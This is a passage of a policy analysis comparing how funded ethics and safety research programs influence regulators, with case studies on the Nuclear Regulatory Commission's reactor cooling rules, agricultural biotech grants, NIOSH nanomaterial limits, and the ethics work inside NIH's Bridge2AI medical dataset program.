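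They may be right about the topics and methods, but being close to the scientists also let ELSI specialists question the plan to rely on one main donor for the reference genome. This closeness helps less if ethicists join after the main design choices have been made, as can happen in AI projects.

### Ethics in the BRAIN Initiative

NIH's neuroethics work combines several of these approaches. Its advisers offer guidance to scientists who are planning studies, and in 2018 they and their colleagues published eight guiding principles for the initiative, including putting safety first, protecting the privacy of brain data and watching for malign uses.

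A team at Baylor College of Medicine used one of NIH's neuroethics grants to interview researchers developing adaptive deep brain stimulation, in which an implant records brain activity and adjusts its electrical pulses in response. The team asked about issues such as data privacy, patients' control over the device and what happens to participants when a trial ends. A volunteer who benefits from the implant may need new batteries and expert care for years after the trial, with nobody obliged to pay.

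This research is happening early, while many of the devices are still in trials, and some of it is about how the devices themselves affect patients. The team could therefore point out the cost of long-term care while companies and trial sponsors still had time to plan for it. But the neuroethics program is based on the assumption that NIH should develop tools to record and alter brain activity. The advisers can recommend more caution about a particular use, but they cannot stop NIH from funding it.

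## Formal links between funded research and regulators

The BRAIN Initiative's neuroethics advisers answer to NIH. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell brain implants, has no duty to ask what the neuroethics grants have found. Some of the other programs formally link research to a regulator, but what these links require ranges from very little to a great deal.

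| Link, from weakest to strongest | What it requires | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | ELSI grants; BRAIN neuroethics grants |
| A stated purpose | The funder should pay for research that helps regulators | Agriculture Department grants; the occupational safety institute's work on nanomaterials |
| A duty to consult | The funder must ask a regulator for advice before choosing research areas | Agriculture Department grants |
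| A say in choosing projects | Regulatory staff can ask for particular studies | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Research run by the regulator | The body that writes the rules also commissions the experiments | Nuclear Regulatory Commission; NIH for recombinant DNA, by practice more than by law; EPA's part of the nanotechnology program |
| A duty to revise | The regulator must reconsider its rules when results arrive, or at fixed intervals | None of the six programs |

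Air pollution law comes closest to requiring regulators to revise their rules. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its air quality limits every five years against the latest science and to change them if appropriate. EPA often misses the deadline, but because of this requirement, it already had to make a decision that depended on the Health Effects Institute's reanalysis of the Harvard data when the institute published it in 2000.

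### Engineered crops and grasses

Under the U.S. Code, the Agriculture Department's biotechnology grants, funded under the 2 percent clause, are meant to identify the environmental effects of biotechnology and to "help regulators develop long-term policies" on introducing it. The law gives priority to research on limiting the risks of engineered organisms, tracking their spread, measuring how their genes pass to wild and farmed relatives, and comparing their use with other ways of farming.

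The duty to consult the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which regulates engineered plants, does not require APHIS to propose a study or use the results. The secretary of agriculture coordinates with EPA's research office only to avoid duplicating research.

The 2026 call for proposals goes further than the law. NIFA tells applicants that regulators have to answer four questions about an engineered organism: whether it poses a hazard, how likely the harm is, how severe and widespread the harm would be, and whether an unmodified organism, or one with similar traits produced another way, would do the same. NIFA prefers exploratory research that "relates specifically to federal regulatory needs". It also encourages applicants to send a letter of intent describing the expected outcomes for regulators. Because NIFA funds about a third of applications, it has some room to pick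 the ones that regulators need most.

However, the call does not list the decisions regulators expect to make or the data they lack for those decisions. It excludes research on food safety and human health, so the grants are of little use to FDA on those subjects. It also says projects should align with the department's general research priorities, the first two of which are making farms more profitable and expanding markets for farm products. A study showing that an engineered crop spreads too easily would not obviously help with either, though it might fit a third priority, protecting agriculture from invasive species.

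It is hard to find a regulatory decision that one of these grants clearly changed. APHIS cites many studies in its assessments, and the grants may well have paid for some of them, but nobody seems to have traced particular grants to particular decisions.

The clearest case of research changing what APHIS did came from an EPA laboratory. In 2003, Monsanto and the lawn care company Scotts asked APHIS to lift its controls on their creeping bentgrass, a golf course grass engineered to survive a weedkiller. EPA scientists in Oregon placed ordinary grass plants at various distances from a large field trial and found that pollen had carried the new gene as far as 21 kilometers. They published this in September 2004, and that month APHIS announced that it would prepare a full environmental impact statement. The finding delayed the grass for years, but APHIS lifted its controls in 2017.

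APHIS had less evidence about alfalfa, a crop grown for animal feed. It approved a weedkiller-resistant variety in 2005 without a full impact statement, and in 2007 a federal judge ruled that this was unlawful. APHIS had assumed, without examining the question, that farmers who wanted ordinary alfalfa could keep the engineered gene out of their fields. Gene transfer had been on the grant program's list of priorities since at least 2002, so the grants were meant to fill this kind of gap.

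Sometimes researchers can't get the material they need. Allison Snow, an ecologist at Ohio State University, led a study of wild sunflowers that carried an engineered gene for insect resistance, and the Agriculture Department partly funded it. The plants made more seeds than ordinary wild sunflowers, which suggested that the gene could spread. In 2002 the two companies that controlled the gene and the seeds refused to let the team use either for further work. A duty to consult APHIS doesn't solve this problem, because it gives grantees no right to a company's products.

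### Research on request at the NRC

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own research office and can also request research from other federal agencies. Under 42 USC 5845, those agencies must cooperate in setting priorities for the research services the NRC requests, and must supply those services at the NRC's expense.

Much of the NRC's research starts with a "user need request" from the staff who license and oversee reactors, typically for research or analysis to support a regulatory decision. According to the NRC, these staff and the research office must agree on the request and a project plan, with clear objectives and deliverables, before any research begins. The researchers therefore know who wants the results and why, while ELSI grantees often do not.

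The office also checks what companies tell the regulator. A company that wants to use a new kind of fuel submits test data and calculations, and NRC researchers may run separate calculations to see whether they get similar results. Thomas, an official in the research office, describes part of its job as developing the technical basis to confirm the industry's methods and data. The office maintains its own computer models for this work, including FAST, which the NRC uses to study new fuel designs.

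A request system works badly if people ask for the wrong research. The NRC inspector general's *Audit of NRC's Process for Developing and Coordinating Research Activities* recommended involving senior managers from both the requesting offices and the research office earlier, to make sure researchers understood each request and had the means to carry it out. The NRC also pays for "anticipatory" research on technologies that may raise regulatory questions later. The research office starts some of this work without a request.

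### From a failed cooling test to a looser rule

The emergency cooling tests in Idaho led to two rule changes, one stricter and one looser. The early tests used a model with a core only nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor. The Atomic Energy Commission nevertheless tried to keep the results from the public and the congressional committee that oversaw it, according to an official NRC history. Yet its interim criteria of June 1971 could force some plants to run at lower power. Because the commission licensed reactors, it could not easily ignore evidence that its calculations might be wrong.

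The final rule of 1973 set a limit of 2,200°F for the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel. It also told companies how to calculate the temperature, in a list of methods known as Appendix K. Since nobody knew exactly what would happen in an accident, the methods were cautious at many steps. Companies had to assume that the reactor had been running at 102 percent of its licensed power and that the fuel gave off 20 percent more heat after shutdown than the standard estimate. They also had to treat the emergency water that arrived during the early rush of steam as lost, which is roughly what had happened in the Idaho model.

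Tests at LOFT, the larger test reactor in Idaho, could show how much caution was necessary. In two tests in 1978 and 1979, operators simulated a large pipe break with nuclear fuel in the core. Leach and Linebarger report in *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* that water rewetted the fuel rods across the whole core, limiting their temperature. For the second test, the NRC compared several computer predictions with the measured peak temperature. A model built for licensing calculations was too high by about 575 kelvins (more than 1,000°F), while a newer model, meant to be realistic, was too high by about 50 kelvins. According to another NRC report, the cladding temperature still stayed well below the licensing limit in later tests with more power and less emergency water.

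The NRC acted on these results in stages. According to a later NRC summary, the staff told the commissioners in 1983 that companies could use statistical analysis to justify dropping any cautious assumptions from their models that Appendix K did not strictly require. In a draft paper for the commissioners, *Revision of the ECCS Rule Contained in Appendix K and Section 50.46*, the NRC then asked whether the rule on emergency core cooling systems (ECCS) should itself reflect the research. The NRC proposed a new rule in March 1987 and made it final in September 1988. It set out the evidence, with 736 references, in its *Compendium of ECCS Research for Realistic LOCA Analysis* (LOCA stands for loss-of-coolant accident).

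The new rule kept the temperature limit and gave companies a choice of how to show that they met it. They could still use Appendix K, which produces one deliberately pessimistic number. Or they could calculate what would realistically happen, estimate how uncertain the calculation was, and show a high probability of staying within the limit. The NRC had already accepted one way of doing this:

95th percentile of the peak cladding temperature ≤ 2,200°F

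There should be at most about a 5 percent chance that the true peak temperature in such an accident would exceed the limit. Because realistic calculations gave lower temperatures, some plants could run at up to about 5 percent more power. The NRC estimated in the Federal Register (1988) that this would save each plant between $18 million and $127 million over time and add negligible risk.

This is the best-documented influence in any of the six programs. The NRC said it was changing the rule because of the research, and the old rule is on record. It is less clear that the research was necessary, because the industry wanted the change and 19 industry commenters supported the proposal. Most plants designed by General Electric had already obtained relief under the 1983 policy. But before the tests the NRC could not have said how large the safety margin was, so it would have had trouble defending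 a smaller one. One critic argued that the rule was illegal because its only purpose was to save money. The NRC replied that safety margins exist to cover uncertainty and that it made sense to reduce them as the uncertainty fell.

The research also showed that one of the approved heat transfer formulas, Dougall-Rohsenow, could overstate how well the fuel would cool. The NRC took the formula off its approved list, but let companies that already used it continue until they made changes that lowered their calculated peak temperature by at least 50°F. The NRC reasoned, soundly, that the approved models still overestimated temperatures overall. Still, companies could keep using the formula for years, whereas the reassuring results took effect within about a month.

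Research can also influence a rule without much changing what companies do. According to the NRC, most cooling evaluations in 2000 were still based on Appendix K. A realistic analysis was expensive to prepare, and a plant with enough margin had little to gain from it.

### Narrow questions and smaller budgets

One objection to close links is that they limit research to questions the regulator already asks. The cooling research, for example, concentrated for years on the sudden break of a large pipe, the accident the licensing rule was based on. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the slow leak and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. A 1975 NRC study had already found that small leaks contributed more to the risk than large breaks did. After the accident, the LOFT program turned to smaller leaks.

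By 1988 the NRC considered a large break so unlikely that the choice between the two methods of calculation had little effect on public risk. So the research with the clearest influence on a rule was about an accident that mattered rather little to public safety. Rules can also shape the experiments. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026) describes how changes in the cooling criteria affected the way researchers tested fuel and interpreted the results. This matters again because companies want to keep fuel in reactors longer, and such fuel may fragment in an accident.

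Anticipatory research is the obvious remedy, but it is easy to cut because no pending licensing decision depends on it. The NRC's research budget peaked around 1980, when the agency was paying for LOFT, and fell by well over half during the next two decades. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors, so the regulator had fewer new designs to judge. *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Thermal-Hydraulic Research Program* (1993), by Sheron, Shotkin and Baratta, discussed how to maintain expertise in the field. Shotkin had been the NRC's listed contact for the 1988 rule.

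A second objection is that research inside a regulator depends on the regulator's political fortunes. In February 2025, President Trump ordered independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reports that, in practice, the NRC's draft rules become public only once the agency and the White House agree on them. In May 2025, Trump also ordered the NRC to reform itself and speed up licensing. The agency is now organized around new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste, according to Nuclear News' *NRC reorganization update* (2026).

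The research office survived as a separate unit that serves the whole agency. But the NRC said in April 2026 that it would rank research by its expected contribution to "critical licensing and oversight projects", make sure the program was "right-sized", and draw on other agencies' work, including that of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The office will grow, but at least partly because it is taking over staff training, so its size will be a less reliable measure of how much research it does. Tying research more closely to current projects may make it more useful in the short term, but it will probably also make the Three Mile Island problem worse.

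Using the Energy Department's work saves money, but the department also promotes nuclear power. In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets applicants for commercial licenses reuse data from the Energy and Defense Departments (Wilkinson 2026, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*). The more the NRC relies on the Energy Department's data, the more it needs researchers who can check them. GAO's *Nuclear Power* reports that the NRC expects a big increase in applications for advanced reactors, which may leave it less time for these checks.

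A formal link to research also does not stop a regulator from changing rules for other reasons. By September 2026 the NRC was revising 47 regulations through 27 rulemakings. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senators asked for the technical, scientific or other basis of each change. The NRC could answer easily if the research office had supplied a compendium like the 1988 one for each change.

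### Exposure limits for nanomaterials

Close links also do little good if the research agency has no authority to act on its findings. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health studies workplace dangers and recommends limits, but only the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a separate agency in the Labor Department, can turn a recommendation into a rule for most workplaces.

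In 2011 the institute recommended limits for titanium dioxide, a white powder used in paint and sunscreen. Rats that breathed large amounts of it had developed lung tumors, and the danger seemed to depend more on the total surface area of the particles than on their weight. A gram of very small particles has far more surface than a gram of larger ones. The institute's scientists fitted dose-response models to the rat data, most of which came from other laboratories, to find an exposure that would keep the added risk of lung cancer below 1 in 1,000 over a working lifetime. The recommended limits were 2.4 milligrams per cubic meter of air for fine particles and 0.3 for ultrafine ones, including nanoparticles.

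For carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon that make materials stronger, the institute relied more on its own experiments. Its researchers put nanotubes into the lungs of mice and found inflammation and lasting scars. To set an exposure limit, they also used rat inhalation studies by two German chemical companies. In a 2010 draft, the institute proposed a limit of 7 micrograms per cubic meter, about the lowest level the standard method could then measure reliably. By 2013 it could measure lower concentrations, so it reduced the recommended limit to 1 microgram per cubic meter. It did not claim this would remove all risk.

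OSHA did not adopt either recommendation as a rule. Its limit for titanium dioxide, 15 milligrams of total dust per cubic meter of air, dates from the early 1970s and does not distinguish nanoparticles from larger ones. It had no limit for carbon nanotubes. The nearest equivalent, for fine synthetic graphite dust, was 5 milligrams, 5,000 times the institute's recommendation. To issue a new limit, OSHA has to show that workers face a significant risk and that employers can feasibly comply, and then defend these findings in court. GAO found in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard.

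OSHA also had little part in paying for the research. According to the Congressional Research Service, 16 of the 27 agencies in the nanotechnology initiative in 2013 had received money for nanotechnology research. The other 11, including OSHA, had no research budget.

The recommendations may still have made some workplaces safer. OSHA itself advised employers to follow the nanotube limit, and a careful company or its insurer might do so without a rule. An inspector can also use a recommendation as evidence that an employer knew of a hazard, but ignoring the limit is not in itself illegal.

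Mining law creates a stronger link between the same institute and a regulator. When the institute recommends a mine safety rule, the secretary of labor must respond within 60 days by proposing it, sending it to an advisory committee, or publishing reasons for refusing. Congress could have given OSHA the same duty to respond without giving the institute any power to write rules.

### What the ELSI advisers said in 2005

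The ELSI program has no regulator waiting for its results, and its own advisers saw this as a problem. The ELSI Research Advisors wrote in their *Report to the National Advisory Council for Human Genome Research* (2005) that the program was "statutorily" unable to develop policy recommendations or present them effectively. They took most of this from the 1992 House committee report and added the word "statutorily."

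That word is a little misleading. A year before the 1993 act, the House committee was describing how the program worked. The act doesn't forbid anyone to turn the results into recommendations, but it doesn't assign anyone to do so.

According to the advisers, the committees that had made genetics policy over the years had used ELSI research, but none knew it well enough to pass it on consistently to policymakers or to tell researchers what data policymakers needed. The NRC's licensing staff, by contrast, tell researchers what they need every time they send a request. Some genome scientists also confused ELSI research with the enforcement of rules on human subjects, which was the job of a different federal office. As a result, the program attracted some of the resentment usually directed at regulators, although it had no regulatory power.

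Dolan and colleagues recount that in 2003 the advisers suggested that ELSI researchers build up knowledge and the genome institute's policy office bring it to policymakers. The program then chose to fund research centers that would, among other things, turn their own findings into policy options. No regulator was asking for particular results, so the program was paying academics to find users for their work. The advisers projected that the centers' share of the ELSI budget would rise from about 19 percent in 2004 to 52 percent in 2009 if the institute renewed the first centers and added new ones. They noted that new projects proposed by individual researchers would get less than 14.5 percent of the budget in 2005.

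### Does the link make the difference?

The simplest reading of these cases is that a strong formal link to a regulator makes research influential. The NRC has the strongest link of the programs created by law and the clearest effect on a rule. The ELSI program has no such link, and most of its influence was indirect or had other strong causes.

The other programs fit this pattern less well. The agriculture grants have a stated purpose and a duty to consult, but little visible influence. NIH had no legal duty to use the results of its recombinant DNA experiments in its guidelines, but it did so because it was responsible for both. Reactor research changed the cooling rules both before and after 1974, although in the earlier period the agency that promoted nuclear power controlled the research and tried to hide the results. The ELSI Working Group influenced the employment commission's position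 on genetic discrimination just by asking it a question and continuing to raise the subject.

Where research had influence, someone with the power to change a rule usually needed it to make a decision. Systems for requesting research and deadlines for reviewing rules can create that need deliberately. Including a clause that research should help regulators is probably not enough on its own, and neither is a duty to consult if the regulator has nothing specific to ask for.

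Even this conclusion is uncertain because Congress did not assign formal links at random. It gave the NRC a research office because reactors already needed licenses and their failures could kill many people. Reactor hazards are also easier to measure than the harms that ELSI researchers study, so a request system at the genome institute might have produced clearer questions but no conclusive answers.

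Agriculture would be a fairer test of the idea because the hazards are physical and the grants already exist. Congress could let APHIS staff request specific studies before ruling on a crop, and require APHIS to explain in its decision how it used the results. If the grants still changed nothing, the absence of a formal link would be a poor explanation for their lack of influence.

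## The ethics components of NIH's Bridge2AI program

The Bridge to Artificial Intelligence program, or Bridge2AI, pays researchers to build medical datasets that others can use to train AI. NIH announced it in September 2022, with about $130 million to spend over four years. The agency made four awards for building datasets and three for a coordinating center, according to Nextgov's *NIH Injects $130M to Provide Quality Tools, Data for AI in Medicine*. The four dataset projects collect data on diabetes, collect voice recordings, map the structure of human cells, and combine patient records from 14 hospital sites.

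Like the genome project's ELSI program, Bridge2AI funds ethics work from the budget of the science it concerns, but it puts most of the ethicists inside the projects. They work only on data, because NIH's *Frequently Asked Questions* rules out using the money to develop AI models. They can influence whose data go into a dataset and who may download it, but other people will build the models later with separate funding.

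### What NIH asked of applicants

In its May 2021 call for the data projects, NIH required every proposal to include six modules, covering ethics, teamwork, data standards, software tools, data collection and training. Each module needed its own research plan, milestones and budget, so a team could not meet the ethics requirement with a brief statement of intent.

NIH said it wanted a culture of ethical inquiry "rather than compliance". Applicants had to state which ethical questions they would study and how the answers would affect the way the data project was planned and run. NIH suggested topics such as how people can consent to open-ended uses of their data, and how to protect privacy when researchers merge genomes with retinal scans. It also asked the ethicists to anticipate problems with how others might use the data.

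The ethics module had formal authority. Data collectors had to follow its ethical framework, and the people setting data standards had to use its principles. In June 2021, an NIH official, Shurjo Sen, told potential applicants that ethical concerns were as important as scientific merit, according to the summary of NIH's *Bridge to Artificial Intelligence (Bridge2AI) Town Hall* (2021).

Other terms in the call gave the data priority. NIH described datasets as the program's "primary product" and required teams to start sharing data by the second year. It warned that it might restructure or terminate projects that missed its goals for making data available, but did not attach a similar warning to the ethics goals. Each project's leaders had to include a biomedical or behavioral scientist and a data scientist, but did not have to include an ethicist. NIH defined "ethical and trustworthy" AI at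 some length without saying what would make a dataset "ethically sourced", although ethical sourcing was part of the program's first objective.

NIH kept the right to fund an ethics module from one bid and a data collection module from another, and to later cut or end any module that had become less relevant to the program's goals. It could do this easily because the awards were "other transactions", which are neither grants nor contracts and let the agency negotiate separate terms with each recipient.

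NIH also built the coordinating center from parts of different bids. It planned six units, or cores, including one for ethics, but required each bidder to propose only an administrative core and at least one other. The winning ethics core came from a bid called FABRIC. NIH's *Admin Core (FABRIC)* describes a plan to organize five other cores, each led by a different institution. In fiscal 2024, FABRIC's administrative core received $1,506,075 and its ethics core $1,160,666. Together these equal the total in NIH's *A FAIR Bridge2AI Center (FABRIC)* (2024), so NIH apparently did not fund the bid's other four cores.

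Another bid, led from Colorado, proposed cores for teamwork, training and standards. A third, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), offered its own ethics core, according to NIH's *Building BRIDGEs*. Choosing cores separately let NIH pick the ethics team it thought best, but the ethicists then had to work with people who had planned a different center.

### Four percent or more

Bradley Malin, who works on biomedical data, and Ellen Wright Clayton, a pediatrician and law professor, were chosen to lead the ethics core with colleagues in Texas and California. Their employer, Vanderbilt University Medical Center, said it would receive $5.2 million over four years for the core's work:

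$5.2 million ÷ $130 million = 4 percent

Vanderbilt put the whole program at $104 million, which would make the share 5 percent. Vanderbilt's staff make up most but not all of the core, so the core's full budget may be a little larger.

The grant records are roughly consistent with Vanderbilt's figure. NIH's *Ethics Core (FABRIC)* (2022) lists $543,010 for the core's first six months. In fiscal 2024 the core received the $1,160,666 listed in NIH's *Ethics Core (FABRIC)* (2024) and a supplement of $174,623. At these rates, four years would cost between about $4.5 million and $5.3 million.

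The 4 percent figure leaves out the ethics modules inside the four data projects. Each module had its own budget, but NIH does not seem to have published a total. If each project spent $1 million on its module over the four years, the program's ethics share would rise to about 7 percent, and if each spent $3 million, to about 13 percent. Bridge2AI may have spent a larger share on ethics than the 5 percent that Congress requires of the genome institute. But NIH never promised a share, so it had no target to report against.

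The funding was also temporary. Bridge2AI belongs to NIH's Common Fund, which pays for short-term programs involving several NIH institutes. By April 2026, NIH's *Funding Opportunities* page listed the calls for the data projects and the coordinating center as archived, and the ethics core's recorded project period ended on April 30. In March 2026, NIH still called the work "Stage 1", which suggests that it had at least considered a second stage.

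The datasets will probably last much longer than the ethics core. In May 2026 researchers from the program presented more than 30 terabytes of newly available data at a conference. *Bridge2AI at Year 4*, by Ghosh, Lee and colleagues, described the session as a move from design to "tangible impact". Some ethical problems will appear only when outsiders start using the data, and by then the ethicists may have moved on to other work.

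### Ethicists in two AI consortia

The calls show what NIH wanted from ethicists, but the ethicists' daily work may be quite different. The most detailed evidence on that work comes from a 2026 study by researchers in Leadership in the Equitable and Ethical Design (LEED), a project funded by the National Science Foundation. They examined two large consortia that had federal money for biomedical AI research and were required to include ethics work. They read the funding documents and interviewed 17 people, including eight with expertise in ethics, five in computer science or informatics, and a program officer at a funding agency. The researchers do not name the consortia, so their findings cannot be attributed to Bridge2AI or any other program.

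The program officer said that ethics was "front and center", but the ethicists in the projects had trouble finding out what their job was. The funder wanted "ethically sourced" data, and one ethicist complained that "nobody knows what it means". The LEED researchers thought "ethically sourced" also directed attention to how people obtained the data and away from what AI might do with the data.

Without a shared definition of ethics, each profession used its own. Some data scientists said they were already doing ethics, by which they meant correcting bias in an algorithm. One bioethicist wanted to ask who had a say in collecting the data and whom the results might harm, and had heard colleagues say that clinical records stripped of patients' names were not human data. When ethicists asked to join a discussion of privacy tools, the data collection team thought they should stay out of its area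 of work.

A clearer definition might have prevented some of these arguments, but others came from a real conflict, since sharing data widely can speed up medical research and can also expose patients. In one project, people suggested using smart contracts, programs that enforce an agreement automatically, to control how others used the data. The project did not pursue the idea because the lead scientist had promised the funder that the data would be completely open. The scientist's university held the main award and the other institutions were subcontractors, so they had little power to object.

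The way funding was arranged strengthened the lead scientists' position. The funding agencies tied continued support to data-collection milestones, which the lead scientists were accountable for meeting. Ethics work had no equivalent milestones. Money for ethics teams often arrived too late for the teams to form on time. One team planned a community advisory council to comment on how the project collected data, but the council had no budget for a year, and collection began without it.

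This is the study's most worrying finding, because embedded ethics is supposed to provide early advice. Embedding an ethicist in a laboratory does little good if the money arrives after the main decisions. The cause may have been ordinary delay in passing funds from one university to another, but data collection went ahead anyway.

NIH also replaced some of the ethics teams. According to the program officer, reviewers had given those teams low scores, so NIH brought in high-scoring teams from unfunded proposals. An ethicist recalled hearing that the project must drop its planned team and "integrate this new team, that you never heard of". The new teams inherited goals that other people had set, and their original research plans no longer applied.

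NIH cared about ethics, and it was reasonable to look for better ethicists when a project had good scientists but a weak ethics plan. Its mistake was to assume that an ethics team would be as useful after a transfer, because much of an ethicist's usefulness depends on knowing the project's data and having colleagues who will listen. Several people described low trust in the reorganized projects, and one described something close to hostility between the leadership and a project.

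Many of the ethicists ended up waiting to be asked for help. They held office hours and seminars and drafted legal documents. One said that people who came to office hours mostly asked technical questions and rarely ethical ones. The LEED researchers call this arrangement "widget-ization", meaning that the projects treated ethics as a part that could be plugged in when needed. The ethicists had expected to do research that would change how people collected data, though they did not object to consulting itself.

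Even when ethicists did affect a decision, doing so could count against them. One team stopped work on its own study to write a statement about protecting privacy in data the consortium was about to release. The statement wasn't one of the team's listed deliverables, so writing it took time from work the team still had to finish. A program that judges ethicists by their planned papers will tend to discourage this kind of work, although it may be the most useful thing they do.

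Some ethics teams had more influence than others, and the people interviewed mostly credited committed project leaders. One described a leader who made sure that others heard and valued the ethicists, even when they did not fully understand the work. This kept the interviewee engaged and willing to speak up. In another case, a data scientist led the ethics work himself through hackathons, short events where people build software together. He said the work had encouraged "more advocacy and more activism" among the participants, and the team developed shared views about justice without any embedded ethicists.

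These cases suggest that a sympathetic leader can make up for a poor structure, at least for a while. They are a weak basis for designing a program, because a funder that requires an ethics budget still can't make scientists care about ethics. The LEED researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how long the hackathons' effects will last. They recommend giving ethicists shared authority over a project's design and settling the ethics goals before technical work begins.

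The study's seventeen participants cannot represent two large consortia, and the researchers found some of them by asking others for names, which can lead to people who share the same complaints. Nearly half were ethics specialists describing how others had treated them. The LEED group also already had a view of the subject. Its *Publications* page lists the history by Karabin and colleagues, which argued that embedding had narrowed ELSI research. But whether a council had a budget or an ethics team was replaced depends little on anyone's feelings, and the program officer confirmed the replacements.

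### Effects reported by Bridge2AI's own ethicists

People inside Bridge2AI describe it more positively. *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications at every step* (Clayton, Rose and colleagues, 2025), whose 20 authors include all four leaders of the ethics core, describes how the four data projects handled decisions about their datasets. It divides the work into six steps. The first two concern which data to collect and how to handle consent, which depends on where the data came from. The other four concern what happens afterward, including where to store the data, how much control participants keep, and who may see or download the files.

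The projects made different choices about how to gather public input, where to store the data and what to require of people who wanted access. This suggests that NIH's rules gave each project discretion that an ethicist could influence, but it does not show that ethicists caused the differences. A hospital's lawyers could also explain why one project restricted downloads more than another. So could the type of data, since hospital records need different treatment from measurements of cells grown in a laboratory.

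The cell-mapping project's ethicists looked more closely at how people made such choices. For *Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications of Functional Genomics Data Generation and Downstream AI Uses*, Pacia, Stevens and colleagues conducted interviews between June and November 2024 with 18 people connected with the project. They interviewed about 85 percent of the people they could have asked, a much larger share than the LEED researchers reached.

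Some decisions were easy, such as prioritizing transparency. Choosing cell lines was harder. A cell line is a population of cells that descends from one person's tissue and keeps growing in the laboratory. The team had to balance informed consent, diversity and reliability, which can conflict. For example, scientists may know an old line very well even though its donor never agreed to this sort of research. According to Pacia and colleagues, people from several disciplines worked together to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of particular lines.

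This is good evidence that ethical considerations entered a decision that would shape the data. It is weaker evidence of influence, because the interviews do not show which line the biologists would have chosen alone. Bridge2AI paid for the study, and some of its authors worked on the project. The study calls for future research to evaluate how this way of working affects ethical deliberation.

At the May 2026 conference, Ghosh and colleagues gave two more examples. They said privacy ethics drove the development of watermarking tools for the diabetes data. Watermarking usually means hiding a mark in a file so its owner can recognize copies, which could help a project trace who leaked data or shared them without permission. They also said the ethics core's framework shaped the release of the voice data. Voice recordings are hard to make anonymous because listeners may recognize the speaker.

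The watermarking tools are probably the best candidate so far for a change that the program's ethics research brought about. They alter the file a user receives, and data scientists had no obvious need of their own for them. However, NIH had already required every project to plan for privacy and controlled access, so the teams would have needed some safeguards even without ethics research. It is also unclear from the summary of the conference session who proposed the tools or whether anyone had resisted them.

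The LEED study and these accounts could both be right about the projects they describe, since some Bridge2AI ethicists had more standing than the call required. Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics lists faculty member Vardit Ravitsky, who also co-wrote the cell-mapping interview study, as a principal investigator in the program. An ethicist of that rank can raise concerns without waiting for researchers to come to office hours.

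### Bridge2AI and the four design choices

Bridge2AI applicants proposed a sum for each ethics module, and NIH negotiated the final award. The resulting ethics budget was neither a fixed percentage nor an estimate of what it would cost to answer the program's ethical questions. Ethicists had their own budget line, which the BRAIN Initiative's advisers cannot count on having, but it had no minimum. NIH could reduce the amount in any year without asking Congress.

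NIH controlled Bridge2AI, which it had launched to speed up the use of AI in medicine. It chose the ethics teams and decided whether their work remained relevant. Its genome institute handled the UCLA award for part of the coordinating center, and appears from the grant numbers to have handled the ethics core's award too. The institute had three decades of experience with ELSI research by then, so Bridge2AI's ethicists were dealing with an agency that knew their field, but they had no independent body to appeal to.

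Ethicists joined while teams were still deciding what data to collect, but after NIH had decided that medicine needed large datasets for AI. They could suggest better consent forms or a different cell line, but could hardly have concluded that their project should not exist. Studies of how hospitals will use the resulting AI address a later stage, and most of that use is still to come.

Bridge2AI has no formal link to a regulator. FDA reviews many medical devices that use AI, but the call for the data projects does not require anyone to ask FDA what evidence it needs. The strongest link is internal, between the ethics module's framework and the people collecting data. The framework's influence depends on whether project leaders and NIH staff insist on it, since nobody outside the program has a duty to check that it is followed.

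If the earlier programs are a guide, Bridge2AI's ethics work should mainly affect research practice, especially consent and access to data. The ELSI program could act in those areas without persuading Congress or a court, and its specialists helped change the plan for the reference genome. Bridge2AI's ethics work will probably have few effects on regulation, and little of it is likely to continue after the funding ends unless another program takes it over.

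The evidence so far fits this forecast, but the forecast was fairly easy to get right, because people building datasets often produce watermarks and access rules, and four years is too short for most research to influence a regulation. A better test will come if FDA or NIH has to write rules for medical AI data. If officials then adopt the governance steps that Clayton and colleagues describe, and would not have done so otherwise, the program will have had more influence than its design suggests.

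### Terminated grants

In 2025 the Trump administration began ending research grants that it associated with diversity, equity and inclusion. NIH terminated grants on subjects such as health equity and the diversity of the scientific workforce, and according to the LEED researchers these included several AI ethics projects. A federal judge in Massachusetts ruled in June 2025 that many of NIH's terminations were unlawful. In August the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the terminations stand while the case continued, mainly because it thought claims for grant money probably belonged in a different court.

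The terminations are an imperfect test of how well different rules protect money for ethics, because the administration objected to certain topics and did not set out to end ethics research. A percentage rule gives little protection against objections to particular topics. Under the 5 percent minimum in the 1993 act, the genome institute could end a grant on genetic testing and racial disparities, spend the same money on a study of patents, and still comply with the law. The rule protects a field's total funding, so it would help ethicists who could change subject more than those who couldn't.

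Bridge2AI looked vulnerable on both counts. It had no guaranteed funding total. In 2021, NIH had also required every applicant to submit a plan for "enhancing diverse perspectives" and had suggested health disparities as a topic for the ethics modules. By 2025, features that had helped a team win an award had become a liability. The terms of the data projects also gave NIH wide discretion, allowing it to discontinue a module because of "program needs".

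Yet NIH probably let the ethics core finish. The core's fiscal 2024 record gives the April 2026 end date, and the program's researchers were still presenting its framework as a success a few weeks after that. The UCLA part of the coordinating center also continued. NIH (2025) lists a further $126,502 for its award in fiscal 2025, but the award's title no longer includes the words "Diversity, and Ethics". No reason for the change is recorded, but the timing makes a political one plausible.

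New funding was available for work described in more acceptable terms. On April 23, 2025, AIM-AHEAD, an NIH-supported consortium for AI in health, published a call for proposals, *Fostering Trustworthy AI Research to Advance Health and Medicine for All Americans* (2025). It expected to fund about eight projects of up to $800,000 each over two years, or up to $6.4 million in total, which is more than Vanderbilt's four-year budget for the Bridge2AI ethics core. Some questions that researchers had studied as health equity, such as whether a diagnostic model works equally well for all patients, could presumably fit under "trustworthy AI", but research on why some groups had worse data would be harder to describe that way.

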